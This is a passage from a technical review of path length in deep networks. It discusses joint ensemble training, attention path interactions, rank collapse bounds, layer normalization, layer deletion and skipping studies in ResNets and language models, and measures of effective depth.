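*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) examines how this kind of training affects ordinary ensembles. It compares groups of image classifiers trained separately with groups trained jointly on a loss applied to their combined prediction. Separate training gave better results for all eight types of classifier tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For example, five small ResNets reached a combined accuracy of 68.1% after separate training and 62.7% after joint training.

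Their explanation is clearest for predictions of a single number. If members predict $f_j$, their average is $\bar{f}$ and the target is $y$, then

$$(\bar{f}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M (f_j-y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M (f_j-\bar{f})^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error is the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. If the target is 10 and two members predict 5 and 15, each has a squared error of 25, but the variance is also 25, so the ensemble is exactly right. The joint training loss doesn't penalize these members' errors, because they cancel.

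Jeffares and colleagues found this cancellation in four regression datasets. Under joint training, the members' spread often became much larger than the ensemble's error, and dropping a few members at random harmed performance far more than it did under separate training. Subtracting each member's constant offset, while keeping the ensemble's prediction unchanged, typically removed about half of the spread. This subtraction is essentially the mean replacement described above, which should therefore correct part of the problem for isolated paths, but perhaps not all of it.

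The comparison is limited because members of these ensembles are separate networks, whereas a head in the first layer of a six-layer network with two heads per layer lies on 243 of the 729 paths. Training can't adjust one path without changing many others, so paths have less freedom to develop offsets that cancel. But sharing doesn't make the claim of full effectiveness more plausible, because a head on 243 paths can hardly be ideal for each of them. The results of Jeffares and colleagues weaken the inference that a path with a low score has little to contribute, but they don't explain why long paths score lower than short ones.

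A direct test would compare the isolated path with a network trained from the start to use only that path. For example, a path of length three corresponds to a three-layer network with one head per layer. If that network performs the task much better than the isolated path does, joint training left the path less effective than it could have been. Randomly switching off paths during training would instead encourage each subset of paths to work by itself. When Jeffares and colleagues tried this with ensemble members, it reduced the cancellation but made the members weaker, so the ensemble didn't improve.

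### Pairs of paths

The strongest example of a path that is useless alone but useful in company comes from Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths*. Their theory of a simplified attention network, introduced earlier, gives this formula for the prediction on a new input, averaged over the value weights that training could produce:

$$k^\top (K + \tau I)^{-1} Y.$$

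$Y$ contains the training labels, $K$ the similarities between training inputs, and $k$ the similarities between the new input and each training input. The number $\tau$ sets how much error on the training data the model tolerates, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The prediction is thus a weighted combination of known labels, and everything depends on how the network measures similarity. With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, the similarity of inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

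$$K(x,x') = \frac{1}{H^L} \sum_{\pi,\pi'} U^{\pi\pi'} C_{\pi\pi'}(x,x').$$

The path-path kernel $C_{\pi\pi'}$ compares what path $\pi$ collects from $x$ with what path $\pi'$ collects from $x'$. The weight $U^{\pi\pi'}$ measures how closely the learned value weights along the two paths align, and it can be negative. The output of any one trained network is still a sum over single paths, but the similarity involves pairs of paths because it is based on products of outputs, and multiplying two sums produces a term for every pair.

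Tiberi and colleagues illustrated the theory with a network of two layers and two heads per layer, which had to classify noisy sequences by how often they switched between two states. The network has no skip connections, so it has four paths. They designed one path to be good at the task, and it reached about 94% accuracy alone. The other three scored about 50%, which is chance. But two of these made the network worse when combined with the good path, while the third improved it by reducing the effect of noise.

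For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1 and the noise is −2, 0 or 2, each equally likely. One path outputs the label plus the noise, and its sign is correct two thirds of the time. Another path outputs the negated noise, which contains no information about the label. The sum of the two outputs is exactly the label.

In the experiment, the learned weights suppressed the two harmful paths and made the good path and the noise-reducing path strongly negatively correlated. This worked when the network was narrow compared with the amount of training data. In the limit of very wide networks, the theory gives every path the same weight and drops all terms that pair different paths. The harmful paths then remained active, and the full network did worse than the good path alone.

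Scoring each path separately can't distinguish the helpful path from the two harmful ones, because all three have chance accuracy. It also gives no information about the terms for pairs of different paths, of which there are 6 in this network and 265,356 in a network with 729 paths. Refitting the readout wouldn't help if a path carries only noise.

The example was constructed to show the effect, so it isn't evidence of how common such paths are. The theory also leaves out MLPs and computes every attention pattern directly from the original input. However, Tiberi and colleagues found a similar correlation structure in an image-matching network whose weights, including the queries and keys, were learned through ordinary training. Pruning two of that network's eight heads, as described earlier, barely reduced its accuracy on the kind of images it was trained on. To find paths that work together,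 an experimenter has to measure how much a path adds to other paths as well as what it achieves alone.

### A protocol for measuring paths

A well-controlled measurement of accuracy by path length would take these steps:

1. Train several networks from different random starting points, and run each one normally on held-out inputs while recording its attention patterns and normalization divisors.
2. Compute the complete sum for every path length with the recurrence, and check that the sums, plus the bias term, reproduce the full output. Use random samples only to show how individual paths vary, and state their coverage.
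3. Apply the original readout with the missing paths at zero, at their means and at the best constant. Repeat this with the final divisor frozen and recomputed.
4. Fit a linear readout to each sum on separate data, compare it with a control task, and report the result as evidence of what information is present.
5. Report the margin and loss alongside accuracy, and compare every score with a shuffled baseline and with the best score possible from the input that the path can use.
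6. Score all combinations of path lengths, and report each length's result alone, the loss from deleting it and its Shapley value. For a sample of individual paths, also measure the gain from adding each one to others.
7. Repeat the main comparison with recomputed attention, and train single-head networks of matching depth to estimate what each path length could achieve by itself.

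## Rank collapse as an explanation for weak long paths

Dong and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect long paths to do badly. They had proved that attention networks without skip connections or MLPs, and with small enough weights, undergo rank collapse, meaning that all tokens converge to the same vector as depth grows. They inferred that a long path loses the differences between tokens in the same way. But the theorem describes a network whose attention patterns degrade along with its tokens, which isn't true of a path inside a network with skip connections.

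### Distance from identical tokens

To measure collapse, Dong and colleagues subtract from every row of the token matrix $X$ the single vector $x$ that leaves the least behind:

$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top .$$

They call what is left the residual, which is unrelated to the residual stream. They measure its size by taking the largest column sum and the largest row sum of its absolute values, multiplying them and taking the square root. The size is zero only if all tokens are identical, in which case the token matrix has identical rows and therefore rank at most one.

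Complete collapse of a path's output would explain chance accuracy, because the readout would assign the same label to every token in the input. In the sorting task, the eight letters all have different places, so a shared label would be right for exactly one of them, or 12.5%. In the memorization task, where labels are random, a shared label would be right for about half the tokens in a sentence.

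But chance accuracy is weak evidence of collapse. Dong and colleagues also found the direct path useless, although it passes on the token embeddings unmixed and so keeps all the differences between tokens.

### Where the cubic rate comes from

For a single head, Dong and colleagues prove that

$$\|\mathrm{res}(PXW)\| \le \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d}}\,\|\mathrm{res}(X)\|^3 .$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the query-key matrix times the size of the value matrix.

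The cube comes from the attention scores. Write $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + R$, where $R$ is the residual. Up to scaling, the scores are

$$XW_{QK}X^\top = \mathbf{1}x^\top W_{QK}x\mathbf{1}^\top + RW_{QK}x\mathbf{1}^\top + \mathbf{1}x^\top W_{QK}R^\top + RW_{QK}R^\top .$$

The first two terms add the same number to every score in a row, so they don't change the softmax output. The third term is the same in every row. Only the last term can make one position attend differently from another, and it contains $R$ twice. Halving the differences between tokens therefore cuts the differences between their attention patterns to about a quarter. The head then applies these patterns to $R$, which adds a third factor of $R$. Similar tokens attend to nearly the same mixture of positions, which makes them even more similar.

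Repeating the step for $L$ layers gives

$$\|\mathrm{res}(X^L)\| \le \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \|\mathrm{res}(X)\|^{3^L} .$$

If $4\beta/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.5 and the residual starts at 0.9, the bound is 0.36 after one layer, 0.024 after two and 0.000007 after three. Dong and colleagues call this convergence doubly exponential because the exponent grows exponentially with depth.

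The bound shrinks only if the residual starts below $1/\sqrt{4\beta/\sqrt{d}}$, or 1.41 in this example. If the residual starts at 1.5, the bound grows to 1.69 after one layer. With several heads per layer, the number of heads multiplies $\beta$, which makes the condition harder to meet. Dong and colleagues consider the condition pessimistic because they observed collapse well outside the range their theorem covers.

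*Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) states the theorem with $\beta$ multiplied by an extra factor $\gamma$, which depends on the attention weights. If $\gamma$ were 2 in the example, the bound after three layers would be 0.058 instead of 0.000007. The rate is still doubly exponential, but $\gamma$ makes a large difference in a network with few layers.

Dong and colleagues also illustrated the role of weight size with a toy experiment. They trained a single layer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, one step at a time, then applied it repeatedly to its own output. Without a skip connection or MLP, the two points drifted together when the layer was 32 numbers wide. At a width of 128, which gave larger weights at the start of training, the drift was hardly visible.

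### From the theorem to an isolated path

Dong and colleagues infer from the theorem that networks with skip connections rely heavily on short paths, "since the residual rapidly declines as the path length becomes larger". This doesn't follow, because the cubic rate requires each head to compute its attention pattern from tokens that have already become more alike. In a network with skip connections, each head computes its pattern from the full residual stream, which still contains the original embeddings.

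A three-layer network with one head per layer and two tokens shows how much this matters. One token is the number 0.9 and the other is −0.9. Each attention score is half the product of the two tokens' numbers, and the value weight is 1. In the first layer, each token gives itself an attention weight of 0.69 and the other token 0.31, so the head's outputs are 0.35 and −0.35.

Without skip connections, the second head receives inputs of ±0.35. Its attention scores are then close to zero, so its attention is nearly even and its output drops to ±0.021. With skip connections, the second head computes its pattern from the stream, which has grown to ±1.25, and each token's attention weight on itself is 0.83. In the third layer, the stream is ±2.06 and that weight is 0.99.

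The table follows the path through all three heads and gives the size of both tokens' numbers.

| Attention | Input | After head 1 | After head 2 | After head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed along the path | 0.9 | 0.346 | 0.021 | 0.000004 |
| Frozen from the full run | 0.9 | 0.346 | 0.225 | 0.218 |

Both rows use the same weights, but their final outputs differ by a factor of about 50,000. With frozen attention, the third head barely brings the tokens closer together, because the growth of the residual stream has sharpened the head's attention pattern.

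With recomputed attention, an isolated path is a single-head network without skip connections, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem could then explain why long paths scored so badly in Dong and colleagues' experiment, but the cause would be isolation, which removes the input that later heads normally use to compute their attention weights. The same path in the full network would not collapse at the rate the theorem predicts.

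Dong and colleagues derived a bound for networks with skip connections, which they describe as "vacuously large". With one head per layer, three layers and the numbers used above, it is about 200, compared with 0.000007 without skip connections. They also prove that, for infinitely many choices of weights, the residual of a network with skip connections is at least as large as its input's at any depth. The simplest example sets all value weights to zero, so the heads contribute nothing. The proof shows that collapse is avoidable, but provides little evidence about trained networks, whose heads do contribute.

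*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) offers theoretical support for this account of the cubic rate. It modifies attention so that each layer inherits part of its attention scores from earlier layers. Because attention then doesn't depend entirely on the current tokens, the bound on the residual falls by a roughly constant factor per layer instead of doubly exponentially, even with every skip connection removed.

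### How fast fixed patterns contract

Frozen patterns can still make tokens more alike, because each head outputs weighted averages. Take the pattern

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the tokens carry the numbers $u$ and $v$, the difference between the outputs is $(0.8u + 0.2v) - (0.2u + 0.8v) = 0.6(u - v)$. Each further head with this pattern multiplies the difference by 0.6 again, so 22% of it remains after three heads and 5% after six. Reducing the difference a thousandfold takes 14 heads. Dong and colleagues estimate that an ordinary product of attention patterns would need about a dozen layers for that reduction, compared with two or three at the cubic rate.

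For any pattern, the largest share of the spread between tokens that can survive is

$$\tau(P) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,j}\sum_k |P_{ik} - P_{jk}| ,$$

which is half the total difference between the two rows that differ most. For a path, the share is at most the product of these numbers over all its heads. The value can be anything from 0 to 1:

- A pattern that swaps two tokens has $\tau = 1$. It copies each position's content to the other and shrinks nothing, so a path could go through a hundred such heads without collapsing.
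- A pattern that copies the first token to both positions has $\tau = 0$, so one head is enough for complete collapse.

Real heads can come close to the second case. *When Attention Collapses* (2024) describes heads in language models that put almost all their weight on a single "sink" token, often the first in the text, from every position, so all rows of the attention pattern are nearly the same. Such heads could make long paths fail without any cascade. If one of the two heads in each layer of a six-layer network put all its weight on a sink token, half the paths of length one would avoid these heads, but only one in eight paths of length three and one in 64 paths of length six would. Accuracy would fall with length even though some long paths preserved every difference.

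Long inputs can have a similar effect. *Mind the Gap* (2024) shows that in randomly initialized attention, a single layer's attention pattern gets closer to rank one as the number of tokens grows. This can't explain much in the sorting and convex hull tasks, because their inputs have only eight and ten tokens. It would also affect short paths, not just long ones.

The difference between a path and a network is clearer in a theory with fixed attention patterns. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) analyses a network that uses the same strictly positive attention pattern and the same weights in every layer. Without skip connections, the tokens always become identical in the limit, apart from overall scale, whereas with them the outcome depends on the eigenvalues of the value and output weights.

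Long paths can blur the tokens even when the network as a whole makes them relatively more distinct. For example, the pattern above leaves the tokens' common part unchanged and multiplies their difference by 0.6. Suppose the head then multiplies its output by −0.5 and adds it to the stream. Each layer multiplies the common part by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and the difference by $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$, so the tokens become relatively more distinct. With +0.5 instead, the factors are 1.5 and 1.3, and the tokens become more alike. In both cases, a path through six heads retains only about 5% of the difference relative to the common part.

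### Trained networks without skip connections

Dong and colleagues tested the theorem on the pretrained language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. They ran each model on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies and measured the residual after every layer as a share of the size of the whole token matrix. When they removed the skip connections, this share fell rapidly towards zero in all three models, both before and after training. Keeping the MLPs did not seem to help.

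They caution that this doesn't show how trained transformers behave, because removing the skip connections causes a "drastic distribution shift" in the MLPs' inputs. They expect that retraining would slow the collapse. *Cutting the Skip* (2025) describes an earlier method that trained transformers without skip connections by modifying attention to keep tokens from becoming too similar, so collapse is not inevitable in a network built to work without these connections.

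The experiment also removes the skip connections for every head at once. This matches the theorem and resembles path isolation with recomputed attention, but it isn't evidence about paths with frozen attention.

Skip connections seem to keep token representations distinct during training. *Force without transmission* (2026) caused rank collapse in small transformers by weakening their skip connections, then continued training copies of them with extra loss terms intended to restore the rank. None of these terms reversed the collapse.

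However, skip connections don't prevent collapse at every depth. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports experiments that repeatedly fed the final tokens of GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B back into the first layer. Across 100 random prompts of 200 tokens each, the tokens converged even with skip connections. But the models ran far beyond their trained depth, so the result is weak evidence about a single pass.

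### Masks and layer normalization

The cubic bound doesn't cover models that generate text. As Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, point out, the proof requires every token to attend to every other, whereas the mask in a model like GPT-2 hides later positions. They prove that masked attention without skip connections still collapses, provided that all tokens can attend to some common token, directly or through others. Their bound after $t$ layers is a constant times

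$$(1 - \epsilon^r)^{t/r} ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the smallest weight that the mask allows and $r$ is the number of steps that the common token's information needs to reach every other token.

With $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $r = 1$, the bound falls to 18% of its starting value over six layers. With $r = 2$ it falls only to 82%, so masks that restrict attention to nearby tokens slow the collapse. Sharply focused attention also slows it by making $\epsilon$ smaller. The bound falls exponentially rather than doubly exponentially. The argument requires only a lower limit on the attention weights, whether or not they come from collapsing tokens, so it suits paths with frozen attention much better than the cubic bound does.

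Wu and colleagues also refute Dong and colleagues' claim that layer normalization "plays no role". Dong and colleagues had absorbed normalization into the value matrix, which is the error noted earlier. Wu and colleagues construct a network without skip connections in which normalization keeps two tokens apart at any depth.

In a version of their example, the first token is at $(0, 1)$ and attends only to itself, while the second is at $(-0.5, -0.866)$ and attends equally to both. Averaging moves the second token to $(-0.25, 0.067)$. The value matrix then adds twice the token's first coordinate to its second, which gives $(-0.25, -0.433)$, and normalization to length one returns the token to $(-0.5, -0.866)$. The first token also stays in place. The value matrix cancels the pull towards the first token, and normalization restores the length lost in averaging.

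Whether normalization prevents rank collapse depends on the weights. Wu and colleagues prove that if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, tokens still collapse under normalization for a broad class of inputs. In randomly initialized versions of BERT with only attention layers, adding normalization alone kept the tokens from collapsing. In pretrained versions, it helped only in combination with other components. Complete pretrained models, including BERT and GPT-2, kept their token matrices at full rank, although the tokens pointed in increasingly similar directions.

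Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, reaches a seemingly different conclusion, that layer normalization neither helps nor hinders. But that result concerns exact rank, which is a poor measure of how different tokens are. The rows $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.000001)$ form a matrix of rank two, although the tokens are identical for most purposes. Rescaling each token by a positive number doesn't change the exact rank, but it can change how quickly tokens converge over many layers.

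Cirrincione also argues that skip connections obstruct collapse without help from MLPs, and treats this as a correction to Dong and colleagues, who had already called skip connections crucial and given MLPs a smaller role. According to the new theorem, adding the attention output to the stream raises the rank for almost every input whose rank is below the maximum. As stated, this guarantees very little, because such inputs are so rare that "almost every" could exclude all of them. Skip connections can preserve differences between tokens, but if all tokens are already identical, attention gives each of them the same output and the rank can't rise above one, whatever the weights.

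### Weak paths or blurred paths

Long paths could also matter little because their outputs are small, even if those outputs distinguish the tokens well. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) examines this possibility in stacks of MLP blocks with skip connections, mostly before training. Here, "rank" means the rank of the derivative of the output with respect to the input. It counts how many independent directions of change in a single input vector still affect the output, and doesn't measure how similar tokens are.

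Everett groups the terms of this derivative by the number of blocks they pass through. If $s$ is the strength of a block relative to its skip connection, multiplied by the square root of the number of blocks, then the terms that pass through $k$ blocks have a combined size of about

$$\frac{s^k}{\sqrt{k!}}$$

relative to the direct path. This estimate is for networks that normalize the stream after every block. When $s = 1$, the combined size is 1 for one block, 0.41 for three and 0.04 for six. When $s = 2$, it is 2 for one block, 3.3 for three and 2.4 for six. Doubling the strength of the blocks is enough to shift the weight from short paths to longer ones.

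Strong blocks make the layers build on one another, but the derivative loses rank in every block it passes through. When blocks are weak, most of the signal bypasses them, which preserves rank but makes the network behave more like an ensemble of shallow ones. In a network that normalizes only the input to each block, the residual stream grows while each block's output stays about the same size, so later blocks become relatively weaker. Everett argues that this preserves rank but makes the deepest layers less useful.

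Dong and colleagues suggest that designers could make long paths more effective by preventing rank collapse. If attention layers face the same trade-off, this would be more complicated, because a common way to preserve rank is to shrink what each layer adds, and that would shrink the long paths most.

Isolating long paths should give different results under the two explanations. If the paths are only small, a readout that normalizes its input should scale them back up, and they may predict well alone. If their outputs are nearly identical across tokens, scaling can't help much, because it enlarges the common part along with the differences. An experimenter could test this by using the recurrence to compute the sum of all paths of each length, then recording the sum's overall size and its residual as a share of that size. Under frozen attention, a residual share that falls by a similar factor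 with every added head would point to ordinary averaging, while a share that holds steady as accuracy drops would rule out rank collapse as the cause.

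## Path length in studies of layer deletion, gradients and depth

Long paths may matter a great deal together even if each one is weak, because there are so many of them. Their combined effect depends on how much a typical path contributes, how many paths there are, and how far they reinforce or cancel one another. Dong and colleagues compared equal numbers of paths of each length, so the accuracies they reported reflect typical paths of each length, not the combined effect of all of them.

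Suppose that each extra head halves the size of a path's output in their six-layer networks with two heads per layer. The table gives the combined size of all paths of each length, both for paths that all push the output in the same direction and for paths whose directions are unrelated.

| Path length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paths | 12 | 60 | 160 | 240 | 192 | 64 |
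| Size of one path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Total, same direction | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Total, unrelated directions | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A path of length three is a quarter the size of a path of length one, but there are so many more paths of length three that, if their directions agree, their total is more than three times as large. Paths of length one would have the largest total only if each extra head cut a path's size to less than a fifth of what it was. Dong and colleagues base their hypothesis about inefficient long-path models on the declining effectiveness of individual paths, but that decline alone isn't enough to support it.

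Dherin and Munn face the same trade-off when they scale down each block's contribution in a residual network. In a network with 100 blocks and a scale of 1/100, a term for two blocks is about a hundredth the size of a term for one block. But there are 4,950 pairs, so together they can add about half as much as the 100 single blocks.

Cancellation can hide paths completely. In a toy network built by Liu and colleagues, one input sometimes seems to contribute nothing because its direct effect on the output cancels its effect through an intermediate neuron.

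### The ensemble view and the size of gradients

The idea that skip connections turn a deep network into an ensemble of shallow ones comes from research on image classifiers. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) defines a path through a ResNet by which blocks it enters and which it skips, so a network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths. A path's length is the number of blocks it enters.

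Their main network had 54 blocks and sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, into ten classes. The average path goes through 27 blocks, and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35.

To see which path lengths matter in training, they measured gradients, which describe how the loss responds to small changes. They ran a batch of images forward through the whole network and chose $k$ blocks at random. They then sent the gradient back through those blocks and through the skip connections around all the others, and recorded its size at the input. They repeated this 1,000 times for each length. The gradient's size fell roughly exponentially as paths got longer.

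Veit and colleagues multiplied the average gradient size at each path length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which they call the effective paths. These make up only 0.45% of all paths.

A gradient that shrinks to 27% of its size in every block would roughly reproduce this range. The table uses that rate and sets the gradient of the direct path to 1.

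| Path length | Number of paths | Gradient of one path | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 0.27 | 15 |
| 11 | 96 billion | 0.00000056 | 53,000 |
| 27 | 1.9 quadrillion | 0.00000000000000044 | 0.9 |

The gradient through a single path of length one is almost 500,000 times as large as through a path of length eleven, but the total gradient through all paths of length eleven is more than 3,000 times as large as the total for length one. So both studies conclude that short paths dominate, but they mean different things. The effective paths in the ResNet are short compared with the average path length of 27 blocks, but most are far longer than the single-head paths that scored best in Dong and colleagues' study.

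The product is also an upper limit, because it assumes that the gradients of all paths of one length point in the same direction. If their directions were unrelated, the total would grow with the square root of the number of paths, and its peak would move from length eleven to length three. An experimenter could avoid this assumption by running a recurrence like the one for $M(L,k)$ backwards through the network. Because path gradients add up exactly, this would give the summed gradient for each length, including any cancellation.

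Short gradient paths don't imply a shallow computation. The forward run uses all 54 blocks and determines each block's derivative, much as the full run determines the attention patterns that an experimenter freezes. Gradient paths also don't divide the output into parts.

Veit and colleagues also trained the network from scratch with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch. More than 99% of the paths through 23 blocks are 5 to 17 blocks long. The new network had an error rate of 5.96%, against 6.10% for the ordinary one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

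This is good evidence that training can succeed without paths longer than 23 blocks, but weaker evidence that 5 to 17 steps are enough, because each active network still applied 23 nonlinear blocks in sequence. Leaving out random blocks can also reduce overfitting and so improve performance on new images, which might hide some harm from the missing paths.

In *Wider or Deeper*, Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016) object that the ensemble has only $n + 1$ members, not $2^n$, because the blocks are nonlinear. But they accept the gradient result and infer that very deep ResNets cannot train their early and late blocks together properly.

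They therefore built an image classifier with 17 blocks, which outperformed a 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet. Their network was also much wider, so the result shows that extra width can replace a lot of depth on this task, but not which paths the deeper network used.

### What layer deletion removes

Veit and colleagues also deleted blocks from the trained network, leaving only each block's skip connection. Deleting a single block usually had no noticeable effect, although blocks that reduced the image's resolution mattered somewhat more. In VGG, an older kind of classifier without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

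The error rate rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks, reaching about 20% with ten blocks missing. It also rose smoothly as they swapped more random pairs of blocks. They saw this as typical of an ensemble, whose performance declines gradually as it loses members. Deleting ten blocks leaves $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths, or about a thousandth, though they report roughly a millionth.

Deletion mostly removes long paths. A path survives only if it enters none of the deleted blocks, and a long path enters more blocks. If we delete $d$ of $n$ blocks, the share of paths of length $x$ that survive is

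$$\frac{\binom{n-d}{x}}{\binom{n}{x}} .$$

For the network with 54 blocks, this gives:

| Blocks deleted | Length 1 | Length 5 | Length 10 | Length 17 | Length 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 91% | 81% | 69% | 50% |
| 10 | 81% | 34% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 63% | 9% | 0.5% | 0.005% | almost none |

Deleting ten blocks removes most of the network's effective paths, although Veit and colleagues argue that the network still works because many of them survive. With the gradient sizes assumed above, the surviving paths of all lengths account for only about 9% of the original total. The network still classified about 80% of images correctly, which suggests that its short paths are highly redundant. This result is little evidence about whether the long paths are useless, because every deletion removes paths of many lengths at once. Deletion also changes the input to all later blocks,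 so the surviving paths no longer carry what they did before.

The formula depends only on how many blocks are missing, but which ones are missing can matter much more. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. When an algorithm chose non-consecutive layers, the model kept 94% of its original accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When consecutive layers were allowed, the model kept 40%. Both choices remove the same number of paths of every length, so path counts cannot explain the difference.

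### Refining one estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explain the deletion and shuffling results without treating the network as an ensemble. They question how a block could work in many different sub-networks if each gave it a different kind of input, and propose that neighbouring blocks all work on the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate, and the following blocks improve it. If one of these blocks is removed, the next receives a less accurate estimate but can still improve it.

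A toy network with four identical blocks shows how this differs from an ensemble. The residual stream carries a target of 16 and an estimate that starts at 0. Each block adds half of the remaining gap, so the estimate goes to 8, 12, 14 and finally 15. Deleting any block gives 14, and shuffling the blocks changes nothing. The blocks are linear, so we can write the final estimate exactly as a sum over paths:

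| Path length | Number of paths | Each path adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 2 | 6 | −4 | −24 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | | | 15 |

The length-one paths overshoot because each block alone would add half the original gap. The longer paths correct for the progress earlier blocks have made. Without the length-two paths, the estimate would be 39. A network can therefore still work after any one block is removed, even if it depends heavily on its longer paths.

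Greff and colleagues tested their view on a 50-layer ResNet. They divided it into four stages and compared the features after each block with their values at the end of the stage. Across 5,000 images, the average error was close to zero in the first three stages but not in the fourth, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block.

This is only weak support for refinement. If the final value is the output of the stage's last block, the error at any point is the sum of the updates still to come. That error would normally shrink as fewer updates remained, even if the updates were random.

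Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, provide a better test. If $F$ is what a block adds to the representation $h$, and $F$ is small, it changes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by about

$$F \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} .$$

Training to reduce the loss should therefore make $F$ point against the gradient, so that each block acts like a small step of gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, Jastrzębski and colleagues found this tendency on average in all blocks, and most strongly in the later ones.

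In two of the four architectures they tested, however, the first few blocks changed the representation drastically, and deleting them severely damaged performance. The other two were more resilient, possibly because they have additional convolutions between stages that do some of the first blocks' work. One of these was a ResNet with 54 blocks, like the main network of Veit and colleagues, so the resilience that inspired the ensemble view may depend partly on those extra convolutions.

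In language models, refinement can change the answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens to read predictions from each layer of Pythia-6.9B. The ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. About 80% of these early guesses changed by the last layer. The researchers call this "Guess-then-Refine".

These studies describe how the whole residual stream changes from layer to layer, so they don't determine the length of the paths that produce each change. A late correction could come from a path through one head or through many.

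### Skipping layers in language models

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) comes closer to measuring paths, because it tests how later layers respond when an earlier one is missing. The authors skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten problems from GSM8K, and measured how much each later layer's contribution to the residual stream changed, as a share of its usual contribution. They recorded the largest value across all tokens and problems.

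Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but affected the final prediction about as much. Late layers thus seem to do important work largely independently of one another. Their contributions are also smaller relative to the size of the residual stream, with a sharp drop around the middle of the model.

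In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token and doesn't compute intermediate results for later use.

Skipping a layer in this experiment removes every path through it and changes the queries, keys and MLP inputs of the layers above. If a later layer still adds almost the same vector, it depends little on the skipped layer. So paths through two or more late layers probably add little in total, unless their effects cancel or another layer compensates for the skipped one.

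But the same results suggest that layers in the first half build on one another. A path could go through many early layers and only one late layer, and still be long. Kim and Lim measured the average dependence between neighbouring layers, which may hide a similar difference between the two halves of a model.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in protein language models. Skipping late layers usually had little effect on the layers after them, and the contrast with earlier layers generally grew with model size. In ESM3, however, the weakest effects came mainly from the earliest layers, so the last layers don't always matter least to the rest of the network.

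Csordás and colleagues also checked whether the model uses more depth on harder problems. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the layer's effect on later tokens. This average did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. But *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that the first token of a multi-token answer takes more layers to emerge than the rest. The two results are compatible, because an answer can become readable later without a longer chain of dependent layers.

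In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. The experiment compared whole layers, so it provides no direct evidence about paths.

### Why effective depth is low

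A low "effective depth" can give the false impression that most layers are idle. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measure how similar the residual stream is after different layers. They compare the streams across 10,000 passages of text on a scale from 0 to 1. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the streams after layers $i$ and $j$, their formula for the effective depth of a model with $L$ layers simplifies to

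$$\frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}} ,$$

which is one divided by the average similarity of all pairs of layers, counting each layer's similarity of 1 with itself. If the streams were completely unrelated, this would equal $L$. If they were identical, it would equal 1.

But each stream contains everything that earlier layers added, so streams are similar even when layers do completely different things. Suppose three layers each add an unrelated update of the same size, and ignore the starting embedding. The similarity is 1/2 between the first and second streams, 2/3 between the second and third, and 1/3 between the first and third, which adds up to 1.5. Counting each pair in both orders and each stream with itself gives a total of $2 \times 1.5 + 3 = 6$, so the effective depth is $9/6 = 1.5$, although no layer repeats another's work.

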